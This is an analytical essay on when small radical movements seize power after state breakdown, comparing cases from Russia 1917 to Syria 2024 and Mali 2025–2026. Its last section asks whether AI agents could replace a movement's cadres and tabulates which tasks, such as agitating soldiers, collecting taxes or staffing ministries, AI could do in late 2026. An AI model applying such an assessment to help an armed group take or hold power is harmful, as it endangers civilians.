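Only four variables remained in the model: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries, and government discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were about 37 times higher in partial democracies whose rival blocs refused to compromise than in full autocracies. Full democracies were not significantly riskier than full autocracies.

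The more demanding test used only information a forecaster would have had at the time. For each year from 1995 to 2004, the researchers estimated the model from earlier data and ranked the countries that were then stable. Of 21 onsets, 18 came in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. But that fifth also included 233 country-years not followed by an onset, so only about one in 14 of its country-years was followed by one. Outside the riskiest fifth, the rate was about one in 330.

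Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, later found that the model's accuracy peaked in the decade used for that test and was relatively poor afterward. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which struck autocracies, explained only part of the decline. The researchers concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

The forecasting study gave limited support to Goldstone's 1991 theory. Inflation, public debt and several measures of population did not improve the forecast once the model included regime type. Factional politics might be the same thing as the elite competition in Goldstone's theory, but the study did not test whether population growth or debt produces factions.

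The model forecasts only the start of instability, not who will win, and it leaves out countries that are already unstable. Goldstone and colleagues treat Afghanistan as a single episode that began in April 1978 and was still going on at the end of 2003, so the Taliban's first victory falls in the middle of that episode. The model also includes nothing about the government's opponents. Some of the 233 false alarms may have been countries where conditions favored instability but there was no capable challenger, and the data cannot separate these from cases where the model was simply wrong.

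### Small bands in weak states

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and Laitin studied civil wars in 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. They identified 127 wars in 6,610 country-years, or 1.92 starts per 100 country-years. Using a regression, they found that among countries with similar incomes, ethnic diversity, lack of democracy and income inequality made little difference to the odds of a war starting in a given year.

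A country in the poorest tenth of countries had about an 18 percent chance of a civil war starting within a decade, against 11 percent at the median income and 1 percent in the richest tenth. Newly independent states had about five times the usual odds in their first two years, and recent political instability raised the odds by about two thirds. Fearon and Laitin interpret income mainly as a sign of how well a state can police its territory. They argue that rebels are weak at first and survive only if the government cannot find them. Many wars that killed thousands of civilians had only hundreds or low thousands of active rebels.

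Income could also matter because poor young men have less to lose by joining a rebellion, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Under either explanation, a weak state lets a small movement survive. Few of the rebels in their data went on to capture the government. The median war lasted about six years, and wars started faster than they ended, so unfinished wars accumulated until the early 1990s. Survival can still help a movement later, because one that has outlasted ten years of raids is already in place when the state fails for other reasons.

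Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009), in *Beyond greed and grievance*, proposed that "where a rebellion is feasible it will occur". On their account, the first organization to take the opportunity sets the rebellion's goals, which do little to explain why the war happened. This is close to the claim that opportunity is the main limit on rebellion, since it assumes that would-be rebels are always available.

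"Beyond Greed and Grievance: Feasibility and Civil War" (2009) divided 1965 to 2004 into five-year periods and estimated the chance of a civil war starting in each. Its main regression covers 71 wars in 172 countries. A country with average characteristics had a 4.6 percent risk of civil war in a five-year period. The risk was still about 14 percent ten years after an earlier war had ended.

Their best evidence for feasibility comes from former French colonies in Africa, whose governments France protected with troops and bases until the late 1990s. These countries had a 2.6 percent risk of civil war, compared with the 8.2 percent predicted from their other characteristics. Motive does not easily explain the gap, because a French garrison makes rebellion less likely to succeed but removes no grievance. The evidence is thin, however, since the sample has only about four wars in 107 French-protected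 periods. Fearon and Laitin found the same pattern before 1990, with 0.65 war starts per 100 country-years in those colonies against 2.4 in the rest of sub-Saharan Africa, but could not rule out chance.

Collier and his colleagues also compare two imaginary countries that differ only in feasibility. The risk is 0.6 percent in the one with French protection, few young men and no mountains, and 32.9 percent in the one with no protection, many young men and terrain like Nepal's. That contrast is much less certain than it looks, because the effects of young men and mountains were both statistically insignificant in their main model.

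Organization may matter more than their hypothesis allows. They estimate that the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, spent $200 million to $350 million a year, several times the budget of the British Conservative Party. Not every country has a group that can raise and manage such sums. Being first did not decide the outcome in Afghanistan, where the Taliban won despite starting two years after their rivals had divided the country.

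### Revolutions return to the city

Most civil wars in these datasets began in the countryside. Revolutions have shifted toward cities, according to the political scientist Mark Beissinger in *The Revolutionary City* (2022). He collected 345 revolutionary episodes from 1900 to 2014, including failures, and defined an episode as a mass siege of a government by its own people aimed at changing the regime.

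In the early twentieth century, revolutionaries typically fought with guns in cities, then moved to the countryside because armies could crush them too easily in town. From the 1980s onward, unarmed crowds increasingly gathered in the center of the capital and relied on their numbers. Beissinger explains the change partly by distance from power. Rebels near the seat of government can disrupt it far more than rebels in the mountains, but the government can also reach those nearby more easily. As cities grew, crowds became large enough to make repression riskier for the government.

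Urban uprisings of this kind last weeks or months instead of years. Their coalitions form quickly among people who agree on little except that the ruler must go, so they struggle to make deep changes afterward. A small movement cannot supply the hundreds of thousands of people needed, but it can compete for power once the ruler has gone, as Khomeini's clerics did.

A well-organized movement may still lose to the army. In Egypt, crowds brought down President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, but the army stayed united and its soldiers were still paid. The Muslim Brotherhood, the best-organized group in the country, won the presidency in 2012, and the generals removed its president a year later. Mubarak had fallen without state breakdown, and the Brotherhood's organization was not enough to keep it in power.

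### How rare breakdown is

None of these studies counts state breakdown separately. Civil war is a poor substitute, since Colombia and India fought rebels for decades with armies that obeyed orders. The rate for all instability, about 2 percent a year, is therefore an upper limit on the rate of state breakdown.

The 141 episodes listed by Goldstone and his colleagues allow a rougher but more relevant estimate. In perhaps 30 of them, the government could no longer rely on its forces, as in Cambodia or Iran. Another reader might count 25 or 40. Thirty breakdowns in 7,500 country-years is 0.4 percent a year, so an average country had about a 4 percent chance of breakdown in a decade.

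That is b in the formula. If a movement raised its chance of winning after a breakdown (w1) from 10 to 20 percent, its overall chance would rise by only 0.4 percentage points per decade. The gain would be larger in high-risk countries. The forecasters estimate that nearly 70 percent of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had an onset within ten years. If one in five of those onsets is a breakdown, as in the whole list, b is about 14 percent there, and the same improvement adds 1.4 points.

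### Who takes over

Beck notes that scholars of revolution have rarely studied outcomes directly. The 21 onsets from 1995 to 2004 are useful for studying outcomes because the forecasters did not choose them on that basis. About six of them involved a breakdown.

None of the following six crises brought a small radical movement to power. Albania's army and police dissolved in early 1997 after pyramid schemes wiped out people's savings, and an election that summer brought the main opposition party to power. A former president took power in Congo-Brazzaville that October with his own militia and Angolan troops. In Guinea-Bissau, a dismissed army chief overthrew the president in 1999 with the support of most of the army. In the Solomon Islands, a militia and part of the police forced out the prime minister in 2000, and an Australian-led force restored order three years later. Côte d'Ivoire split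 in two after a mutiny in 2002, and a former army chief seized power in the Central African Republic in 2003.

Two of the other onsets eventually led to the rebels gaining power. Nepal's Maoists began their war in 1996, but the army never broke, and the Maoists came into government through a peace agreement and an election. Yemen's Houthis, who began fighting in 2004, took the capital ten years later.

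**Somalia.** The government of Mohamed Siad Barre, a general who had taken power in 1969, lost a war against Ethiopia in 1978 and survived on American aid. In 1988 he and Ethiopia agreed not to support each other's rebels. The northern rebels, about to lose their bases, attacked the main northern cities, and Barre's forces bombed those cities in response. The United States cut its aid, and soldiers left for the militias of their own clans. The army officially had about 65,000 men, but Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991.

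The movement that captured Mogadishu immediately split between supporters of a businessman, Ali Mahdi Mohamed, and those of a general, Mohamed Farah Aidid. Their forces shelled each other across the city from November 1991, and around 14,000 people died in four months. The northwest declared independence as Somaliland. No faction had much support outside its own clan, so defectors from the old army strengthened many rival factions.

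Somalia had no working national government for years, and no small movement came close to forming one until 2006. That June the Islamic Courts, a network of religious courts with their own militias, took Mogadishu and soon most of the south. They drew support from several clans and from businessmen tired of paying at roadblocks, much as the Taliban had done. Ethiopian troops drove them out in December.

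Their youth militia, al-Shabaab, then grew into an insurgency that held much of the south and part of the capital until African Union troops pushed it back in 2011. Recent estimates give it 7,000 to 12,000 fighters, about one for every 1,500 to 2,600 Somalis. It faces perhaps 40,000 Somali and African Union soldiers. Like the Taliban before 2021, it has survived but has not been strong enough to take a city that foreign troops defend.

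In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi had kept the regular army weak because he feared coups, and trusted a few well-armed brigades under his sons and allies. When protests began in February 2011, army units in the east changed sides or went home, while those brigades kept fighting. NATO aircraft began bombing the brigades in March, and Tripoli fell in August.

Libya's rebels were mostly militias, each from its own town. The new government paid them from oil money instead of disbanding them, and the pay drew in thousands of men who had never fought. The country held an election in 2012, but armed groups besieged ministries when they disliked a law, and by the autumn of 2014 there were two rival parliaments. Khalifa Haftar, once one of Gaddafi's officers, built an army in the east. The Islamic State, with perhaps 5,000 fighters, took the coastal city of Sirte in 2015 and lost it to militias and American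 aircraft in December 2016. Haftar attacked Tripoli in 2019, but Turkish support for its defenders stopped him, and the country has stayed divided.

Radicals in Libya had weapons and money, and no strong state opposed them. But none could promise the dozens of militias anything better than they already had, and foreign powers intervened against every group that looked likely to win.

**Yemen.** The Houthis, a revivalist movement among the Zaydi Shi'a of the far north, fought six wars against President Ali Abdullah Saleh between 2004 and 2010 without capturing a provincial capital. In March 2011, after snipers had killed about 50 protesters, a leading general and his troops joined the opposition. Saleh resigned the next year under a deal that gave him immunity, but many officers remained loyal to him rather than to his successor, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi.

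Saleh then allied himself with his old enemies, the Houthis, who entered Sanaa, the capital, in September 2014 after a few days of fighting. Most army units stood aside, and the interior minister told the police not to resist. The Houthis probably had 20,000 to 30,000 fighters, though estimates vary widely. Hadi fled, and a Saudi-led coalition began bombing in March 2015. When Saleh tried to change sides again in December 2017, the Houthis killed him.

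The Houthis governed Sanaa and most of Yemen's population for the following decade, while a rival government in the south kept international recognition. They meet the one-year test about as well as the Taliban's first government did. Ten years of war had made them a capable army, but they were able to enter the capital because of the split of 2011 and Saleh's help.

### The cases side by side

The brackets in the third column give the number of inhabitants and then the number of government soldiers or police for each member or fighter. Many of the figures are rough.

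| Case | State force on paper | Movement size | Government's patron | Cause of breakdown | Opening to seizure | Main rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917 | 7.5 million | 200,000 to 350,000 (460–800; 21–38) | Britain and France | War, shortages, mutiny | 8 months | Moderate socialists, Kornilov | Seizure, then civil war |
| Germany, 1921 | 100,000 soldiers | 350,000 (180; 0.3) | None | None | No opening | Elected government | Failed |
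| Hamburg, 1923 | About 5,000 police | 300 (3,500; 17) | None | None, despite hyperinflation | No opening | Elected government | Failed |
| Tallinn, 1924 | Perhaps 15,000 | 230 to 250 (4,600; 60) | None | None | No opening | Elected government | Failed |
| Cuba, 1959 | About 40,000 | Perhaps 3,000 (2,300; 13) | United States, until 1958 | Disloyal officers, failed offensive | 5 months | Other rebels, generals | Seizure |
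| Dominican Republic, 1959 | Perhaps 20,000 | 200 (15,000; 100) | United States, weakly | None | No opening | Trujillo | Failed |
| Bolivia, 1967 | About 15,000 | 50 (80,000; 300) | United States | None | No opening | Barrientos | Failed |
| Cambodia, 1975 | About 250,000 | 68,000 (110; 4) | United States | Coup, Vietnamese attack, false payrolls | 5 years | Sihanouk's followers | Seizure |
| Afghanistan, 1978 | About 100,000 | Perhaps 5,000 (2,700; 20) | Soviet Union | None before the coup | 1 day | None ready | Seizure |
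| Grenada, 1979 | Perhaps 200 | About 50 (1,800; 4) | None | None before the coup | 1 day | None ready | Seizure |
| Iran, 1979 | 413,000 | 3.5 million marchers (10; 0.1) | United States | Strikes, mutinies | 2 months | Liberals, Mojahedin, other clerics | Mass victory, then clerical rule |
| Somalia, 1991 | 65,000 | Clan militias, no reliable count | United States, until about 1989 | Lost patron, clan defections | None | Each other | Division |
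| Afghanistan, 1996 | No national army | Perhaps 25,000 (680; 1) | None after 1992 | Lost patron | 4 years | Massoud, Hekmatyar, Dostum | Seizure |
| Libya, 2011 | About 76,000 | Islamic State, perhaps 5,000 (1,300; no national army) | None | Defections, NATO bombing | None | Militias, Haftar | Division |
| Yemen, 2014 | About 67,000 | 20,000 to 30,000 (870–1,300; 2–3) | Saudi Arabia, United States | Army split | 3 years | Islamists, southern separatists | Seizure of the capital, then division |
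| Afghanistan, 2021 | About 300,000 | 60,000 (670; 5) | United States, until 2021 | Lost patron, unpaid troops | 4 months | Northern strongmen, Islamic State | Seizure |

The ratios do not separate winners from losers. States had between one and 38 soldiers for each member or fighter where a small movement won, and between 0.3 and 300 where it lost. The fifth column separates them better, since only the movements in Afghanistan in 1978 and Grenada in 1979 won against a state with nothing wrong before the attack. The sixth column varies from a day to five years, so a movement too weak when the state first fails may still have time to grow.

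### Is breakdown necessary?

The two exceptions refute the strict version of the claim. In April 1978 President Mohammed Daoud arrested the leaders of the Afghan communist party. Communist officers then attacked his palace with tanks and aircraft, and by the next morning they had killed him. Until that week his army had been paid and had obeyed orders. The party governed for 20 months before Soviet troops invaded to save it from a growing revolt. In Grenada a few dozen men surprised a small army in its barracks and held power for four and a half years.

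Iraq and Sudan are similar cases. Iraq's Ba'ath Party, which had only a few thousand members, took power through sympathetic officers in 1968 and kept it until 2003. In Sudan, officers allied with the National Islamic Front, a small Islamist party, overthrew an elected government in June 1989. Sudan is less clear-cut, because the generals had already sent that government an ultimatum in February. If a state counts as broken down the moment its officers attack it, the strict claim is true only by definition.

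All these movements succeeded either by working inside the armed forces or by surprising a tiny army. Grenada's was the only band of outsiders in the table to defeat an obedient and reasonably united army, and Russell found no such victory among her fourteen rebellions. This supports the weaker claim that small movements almost never win against a working state. Even ten party coups in 7,500 country-years would be little more than one per hundred countries per decade.

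### Is it sufficient?

State breakdown does not usually bring a small radical movement to power. Somalia went fifteen years before any movement came close to governing it, no side has won in Libya since 2011, and the mujahideen fought one another for four years after Najibullah fell in Afghanistan in 1992. Of the roughly 30 breakdowns between 1955 and 2003, small radical movements won perhaps five or six, including Laos in 1975 and Nicaragua in 1979. Counting disciplined rebel armies with less radical aims, such as those that took Uganda in 1986 and Rwanda in 1994, raises the number to about ten. On this count, the chance that any of a country's small movements wins after a breakdown (w1) is between a sixth and a third. In most of the other cases, former rulers, army commanders, broad coalitions or foreign armies took power, or nobody did.

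The winners could absorb people deserting the old state. The Bolsheviks used the Soviet, the Taliban offered safe passage to garrisons, and the Houthis had Saleh's officers. Somali factions could recruit only from their own clans, and Libyan militias only from their own towns. Winners also needed foreign powers to stay out or intervene too late. The Islamic Courts had a broader following than any earlier Somali faction, but lost Mogadishu within seven months because Ethiopia sent its army.

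## Syria in 2024 and Mali in 2025–2026

In late 2024, Syrian rebels brought down Bashar al-Assad's government in twelve days. In Mali, an al-Qaeda affiliate cut off much of the fuel supply to the capital, Bamako, in 2025 and killed the defense minister in 2026, but the government still held the city that December. Both movements came out of al-Qaeda's network, and both fought a weak army whose foreign patrons were busy elsewhere. But the Syrian movement had about five times as many fighters as the Malian one and had spent years running a province.

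### Twelve days in Syria

Assad's family had ruled Syria since 1970. A civil war that began in 2011 nearly removed him, but Russian aircraft, Iranian officers and the Iran-backed Lebanese militia Hezbollah helped him recover most of the big cities. Russia and Turkey arranged a ceasefire in March 2020, and the front lines hardly moved for four years. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which began as al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, controlled most of Idlib province in the northwest. Kurdish-led forces with American support held the northeast, including most of the oil.

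On 27 November 2024, HTS and several allied factions attacked government lines west of Aleppo, Syria's second city. By most accounts they wanted to push back the artillery that had been shelling Idlib, and did not expect to reach the capital. The defenses gave way in two days, and by 30 November the rebels held most of Aleppo. Vladimir Putin later said that 350 fighters had entered a city with 30,000 defenders, who retreated without a fight. The garrison did leave quickly, but Putin's numbers are suspect because he was explaining his own ally's defeat.

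The army fought for several days north of Hama, with Russian air support, before abandoning the city on 5 December. Homs, which commands the road from Damascus to the coast, fell on the night of 7 December. Meanwhile, former rebels in the southern province of Daraa, who had accepted the government's terms in 2018, took up arms again and reached Damascus before HTS did. Assad flew to Russia early on 8 December. His prime minister stayed behind and offered to hand over the ministries.

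Karr's *Is Mali the Next Afghanistan, Syria, or Somalia?* gives a low-end estimate of about 30,000 HTS fighters, or one for every 820 Syrians and one for every five or six government soldiers. The second ratio implies an army of 150,000 to 180,000 on paper.

### Why the Syrian army dissolved

The Syrian pound had lost more than 99 percent of its prewar value by 2024, and a soldier's monthly pay was worth a few tens of dollars at most. Many soldiers bribed their officers to let them stay home, so units had fewer soldiers than were on their rolls, as in Cambodia and Afghanistan. The army had also kept many conscripts for years beyond their legal term. On 4 December, after losing Aleppo, Assad ordered a 50 percent raise for career soldiers.

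Assad's patrons had weakened at the same time. Israel had repeatedly struck Iranian facilities and Iran-aligned militias in Syria after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and Karr notes that the strikes made some of these forces withdraw. Hezbollah had just lost most of its leaders in a war with Israel, and a ceasefire took effect on the day the rebel offensive began. Russia had moved aircraft from Syria to Ukraine, and those that remained could not keep pace with the rebels' advance.

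The army had held its lines for years despite low pay and absent soldiers, so it probably collapsed in 2024 because it lost outside help. The fall of Aleppo spread the collapse to garrisons in the east and south that had never faced HTS. They left their posts within about ten days, much as Afghan outposts had done in 2021. The chance of breakdown, b in the formula, was already high in November 2024, and a well-prepared attack raised it further. A clumsier attack might have stalled outside Aleppo and left Assad in power for years.

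### A successor with practice

Several groups could have claimed Damascus. The southern rebels arrived first, the Kurdish-led forces had more fighters by most counts, and Turkey paid a coalition of factions in the north. HTS took over the government because it had already run one in Idlib, where it had controlled a civilian administration with ministries, courts and taxes since 2017. Checkpoints near the Turkish border alone brought in millions of dollars a month. Residents complained that they got too little for what they paid, and HTS jailed its critics, but it learned to collect revenue and keep a bureaucracy working.

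It had also changed how it fought. In 2019 it opened a military academy under officers who had defected from Assad's army. The academy taught a standard course to fighters from the factions the group had absorbed, and special courses in artillery, drones and special operations. The group also started a drone unit that year, and by 2024 the unit was building reconnaissance and attack drones, including some that exploded on impact. These gave the rebels a cheap substitute for an air force.

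HTS had formally broken with al-Qaeda in 2016. It depended on Turkish troops in the northwest to shield it from a government assault, as the Taliban had depended on Pakistan. Its agreements with Christian leaders in Idlib, which returned confiscated property and permitted public worship, became a model for the offensive. Before its forces arrived, HTS contacted leaders of minority communities and promised them safety, so some towns changed hands with little fighting.

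On 10 December the head of the Idlib administration became Syria's caretaker prime minister. Ahmed al-Sharaa, the leader of HTS, became president in January 2025 and was still governing in the summer of 2026, so the takeover meets the one-year test. His government did not control the whole country, and its relations with the Druze and the Kurds were sometimes violent, but it was the kind of central authority that Libya's rebels never produced. HTS had a large advantage in w1, the chance of winning once the state had failed. It built that advantage during four quiet years when it seemed to have almost no chance of taking Damascus.

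### The fuel blockade in Mali

Mali's army took power in coups in 2020 and 2021, promising to defeat the jihadists. General Assimi Goïta's junta expelled the French forces that had been fighting the jihadists and asked the United Nations to leave. Karr estimates that the junta replaced nearly 2,500 French soldiers and 12,000 peacekeepers with about 2,000 Russian mercenaries. The mercenaries first belonged to the Wagner Group and now serve in Africa Corps, which the Russian government controls.

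The Malian government's strongest opponent is Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), which formed in 2017 when four al-Qaeda affiliates merged. The group's leader, Iyad Ag Ghaly, is a former Malian diplomat who once fought for the Tuareg, a historically nomadic people of the far north. JNIM also operates in Burkina Faso and Niger.

JNIM had long besieged small towns by mining the roads and attacking supply convoys. In the summer of 2025 it extended this method to western Mali, where imports from Senegal arrive, and announced a siege around the towns of Kayes and Nioro du Sahel. In September its fighters began attacking the tanker trucks that supply Bamako. The Counter Extremism Project's *Sahel Monitoring September 2025* (2025) traces this fuel blockade back to the siege in the west. Bamako had blackouts and long lines at gas stations, prices rose, and several governments told their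 citizens to leave Mali.

Under this pressure, local leaders in the besieged towns agreed to stop all armed resistance, follow JNIM's version of Islamic law and pay its taxes. In return, JNIM let markets reopen and farmers go back to their fields. Residents call these agreements "survival pacts", and Karr counts 15 new ones in Mali during 2025. The junta disliked the pacts but allowed officials to help negotiate some, because it could not relieve the towns itself.

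Warner and Charles report in *Assessing African Jihadist State Takeovers* that the government also released 115 JNIM prisoners in the autumn of 2025 in exchange for a temporary easing of the blockade of the capital. The army escorted fuel convoys and attacked the blockading fighters with drones, and supplies improved somewhat in the new year.

### From the April offensive to December 2026

On 25 April 2026 JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg group that wants independence for the north, attacked across the country. The two had fought on the same side in 2012 and then against each other. According to Long War Journal's *JNIM and allied rebels surge across Mali, take several cities, pressure capital*, this was the largest offensive of its kind since 2012. Fighters attacked Kidal and Gao in the north, Mopti and Sévaré in the center, Bamako's airport, and Kati, the garrison town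 outside the capital where the junta's leaders live. A suicide bomber drove a vehicle into the home of Defense Minister Sadio Camara and killed him. Others attacked Goïta's residence but failed to kill him.

The results differed sharply by region. Global Initiative's *Coordinated attacks in Mali shift territorial control and realign illicit economies* (2026) reports that the army and Africa Corps largely repelled the attacks on Bamako and Kati. In the north, Kidal fell quickly, and within days soldiers and Russians also gave up the camp at Tessalit. An FLA official told AFP that the forces there had "just surrendered, as they did in Kidal". JNIM then declared a total siege of Bamako. *Victory for al-Qaeda's Affiliate in Mali Would be a Catastrophe* (Nasrullah, 2026) reports that by June traffic on the last stretch of the road from Dakar had largely stopped.

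The allies attacked again on 4 July, striking towns in the north and center and a large prison south of the capital. The FLA claimed the northern town of Anéfis, though Russian troops kept fighting from a camp there. Bakary Sambe, who directs the Timbuktu Institute in Dakar, said in an AFP report that "the state controls Bamako and a few strategic pockets" (Modern Ghana, 2026). On 18 July the rebels ambushed an army convoy travelling from Anéfis to Gao and killed at least 50 soldiers. *Coordinated JNIM-FLA attacks* (Timbuktu Institute, 2026) adds that the army complained of poor coordination with the Russians, who reportedly lost nobody.

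The army and Africa Corps retook Kidal on 6 October, after months of air strikes. The rebels had withdrawn without a fight. A month later the French broadcaster RFI, in a report on allAfrica, said the town was almost empty and neither the governor nor his administration had returned. The army also held Anéfis and Aguelhoc but had not tried to advance to Tessalit or the Algerian border, where it had lost a battle badly in 2024. A Malian analyst told RFI that the balance of forces in the region had not changed.

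The war was continuing in the same way at the start of December. RFI's 1 December report on allAfrica (2026) describes a new JNIM blockade of Tonka, near Timbuktu, and the brief capture of an army post at the Djenné crossroads in the center. Gunmen had killed an imam who, local sources said, refused to pay JNIM's tax. By official figures, 2,444 schools were closed when the school year began in October, up from 1,800 in 2024 and 1,300 in 2020. The army reported air strikes on "terrorists", but local people said the four men killed in one strike were masons repairing a building.

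### Losing territory without breaking down

A government can lose most of its countryside before the state breaks down. In April, Mali's soldiers surrendered or withdrew from distant northern garrisons, a clear sign of breakdown in those places. Around Bamako and Kati, soldiers fought and obeyed orders even after a bomber killed their minister. Six months later, the army could still assemble a force and send it back to Kidal. The defections stopped well short of the capital, unlike those in Afghanistan in 2021.

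Russian support seems to be one of several things that stopped them. The conflict monitor ACLED judged in April that Russian forces had strengthened the army and prevented a faster collapse of both the army and the regime. Africa Corps, the Russian force in Mali, provides weaker support than the American air force did in Afghanistan, and ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, thinks the simultaneous attacks stretched Malian and Russian troops beyond their capacity. But the Russians stayed after April, and Moscow renewed its support for the junta.

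Drones also help explain why JNIM has not taken cities. The army has between 8 and 17 Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which can find and bomb large groups of fighters on open ground. JNIM's drones are mostly small commercial models that drop explosives, and the group has nothing that can reliably shoot down a TB2. It therefore relies on ambushes and raids that end before the aircraft arrive.

The junta has also given priority to defending cities. International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, published a study of the war for the Sahel's cities on 20 November. According to RFI's summary in allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest*, the April attacks had put the authorities "on the brink of the abyss", but the region's military regimes were far from giving in, had put the cities first and were escorting fuel convoys. This policy gives up villages to protect what keeps an army together, mainly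 the capital, the barracks and the treasury. The state had already done little in many of those villages. Osland, Bøås and Rupesinghe (2026) argue that the jihadists govern there because they do what the state does not. Losing such a village embarrasses the government, but it loses little revenue and few soldiers.

Gold mines fund much of the Malian state. Many of them are in the west, where Karr warns that JNIM's expansion threatens this income. If soldiers in Bamako went unpaid, that would be a more serious sign of state breakdown than the loss of another desert town.

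The army also starts with more goodwill than Assad's had. In surveys by the polling network Afrobarometer from 2000 until the coups, at least 75 percent of Malians said they had some confidence in it. Polls taken under the junta are harder to rely on, since people may be afraid to criticize it. The latest one found that trust fell sharply among people who had experienced serious violence. If the blockade brings the war to Bamako, the army could lose that support, and another officer would then be the most likely to benefit. Two days after the April attacks, the risk analysis firm Stratfor (2026) wrote that the jihadists were unlikely to seize power by force in the coming months, but that their pressure made a military coup more likely.

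### Whether JNIM has the people to hold Bamako

Public estimates put JNIM at about 6,000 fighters, many of them in Burkina Faso and Niger. Mali's regular forces number perhaps 20,000 to 40,000, depending on whether one counts gendarmes and the national guard. The last row of the table comparing JNIM with HTS assumes that every JNIM fighter is in Mali, so the real ratios in Mali are worse for JNIM.

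| Movement | Fighters | Inhabitants per fighter | Government soldiers on paper per fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTS, Syria, November 2024 | about 30,000 | 820 | 5 to 6 |
| JNIM, Mali and Burkina Faso together | about 6,000 | 8,000 | 10 |
| JNIM, if all its fighters were in Mali | about 6,000 | 4,000 | 3 to 7 |

JNIM's odds in soldiers per fighter do not look hopeless, and that ratio has been a poor guide to who wins. The number of inhabitants per fighter matters more for holding a country afterwards. To match HTS's ratio in Syria, JNIM would need about 29,000 fighters in Mali. Bamako alone, with three to four million inhabitants, would take 3,700 to 4,900 fighters at that ratio, which is most of the force JNIM has in three countries. Karr concludes that the group is highly unlikely to seize and govern Bamako in the near or medium term, and expects Mali to resemble Somalia, with government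 cities surrounded by insurgent country. A French journalist who teaches at Sciences Po told France 24, in an article that the Bulgarian site Fakti republished, that the rebels and the jihadists both know they lack the people and equipment to hold Bamako for long.

Warner and Charles offer a different explanation. They rate JNIM's ability to overthrow the Malian government and hold the capital indefinitely as high, but think it lacks the will, because governing is hard, makes leaders easy to find and kill, bores young fighters, and is not the final aim of a movement that rejects national borders. Their evidence for this ability is thin, resting mainly on Kidal, a town of about 25,000, and a southern town of 40,000 that JNIM held for four days in 2025. They also write that JNIM temporarily overran Bamako in April, although other accounts say the army largely repelled the attack. They wrote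 most of the article before the offensive and published it before the loss of Kidal in October.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a movement is unwilling or unable to hold a capital, since one that is unable has good reason to seem uninterested. Outside analysts describe JNIM's plan as attrition. Just Security sees a strategy of wearing down the junta's will and resources, and APA News reports a similar judgment by Crisis Group from before the April attacks. The Soufan Center's *Al-Qaeda Affiliate in the Sahel Could Topple the Government in Mali* (2026) described a more immediate danger, saying the offensive had threatened to topple the junta. JNIM's own statement at the end of April also went beyond attrition, calling on political parties, the army, clerics and traditional leaders to form a common front, overthrow the junta and arrange a "peaceful and inclusive transition". JNIM did not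 claim the government for itself, which is consistent with wanting influence over the next rulers or with knowing that it needs other people's administrators.

Wassim Nasr, a French journalist who has followed JNIM for years, reports that the group agreed to let the FLA govern the northern towns they captured together, provided that the FLA applied Islamic law. An FLA spokesman described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, calling it tactical coordination and saying that communities would decide which version of Islamic law to apply after independence (ABC News, *What to know about the conflict in Mali*, 2026). JNIM wants to rule all of Mali by Islamic law, so the alliance would probably not survive a victory. JNIM is also fighting a damaging war with the Islamic State's Sahel branch, which *JNIM Escalates Sahelian Offensives Amid Fratricidal War with ISSP* (Wójcik, 2026) describes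 as spreading into the coastal states. Much of the urban south distrusts JNIM because the group grew out of Tuareg and Fulani grievances, though it has begun to recruit among the Bambara, the country's largest ethnic group.

JNIM may be able to do more after a collapse than its present numbers suggest, since the Taliban and the Bolsheviks both grew very fast once the old state had failed. But the Taliban could recruit from Pakistan's religious schools, and JNIM has no foreign state behind it. Its newer fighters are often villagers who join for a single attack and then go home. It would also need people who could run a city's water, electricity and police. HTS had trained such people in Idlib, while JNIM has mostly taxed herders and settled disputes in villages.

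However, more people would not have helped JNIM much so far. Air power seems to have limited it more than manpower did in 2026, because the rebels gave up Kidal under bombing and a larger garrison would only have given the aircraft more to hit. The shortage of manpower, which matters for whether AI could replace cadres, would start to hold JNIM back if the Russians left, the drones stopped flying or the army split. JNIM would then have to find several times its present number of fighters, or share control of Bamako with officers and politicians who already have people there.

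## Whether AI in place of cadres changes who wins

JNIM has too few people to hold Bamako, and AI systems that did the work of members might make up for the shortage. Every seizure of power described so far happened before AI agents could do long tasks without supervision. These cases therefore show which work a movement needed people for, but not what would have happened if software had done part of it.

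### What cadres did

Bolshevik soldiers argued with the men in their barracks and told the party's leaders which regiments would join the uprising. Taliban committees telephoned outposts to arrange surrenders. HTS ran courts and tax offices in Idlib for seven years before it governed Damascus. Iranian neighborhood committees patrolled the streets and decided who got fuel. The table sorts this kind of work by what AI systems could do in late 2026. "Can do" means that a system does the whole job about as well as a competent member, with someone checking its work occasionally.

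| Work | AI in late 2026 | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying messages, translating, keeping records | Can do | Couriers when the network fails |
| Writing leaflets and newspapers | Can do | Knowing what readers are angry about this week |
| Agitating among soldiers | Partly | Reaching them, earning their trust |
| Planning | Partly | Judging when to act |
| Negotiating surrenders | Partly | Making fighters keep the promise |
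| Collecting taxes | Partly | The threat behind the demand |
| Judging disputes | Partly | Authority, and enforcing the verdict |
| Staffing ministries | Partly | Work on site, responsibility for errors |
| Guarding buildings | Cannot do alone | Almost all of it |
| Fighting | Cannot do alone | Controlling the machines, holding ground |

Some of the "partly" rows depend on judgment that AI still lacks. In others, the words and records are the easy part. Software can calculate what a shopkeeper owes, for example, but he pays because armed men may come if he doesn't.

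### Task length and judgment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well they work alone by a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of the tasks, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an agent should complete with a given reliability, such as 50 or 80 percent. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

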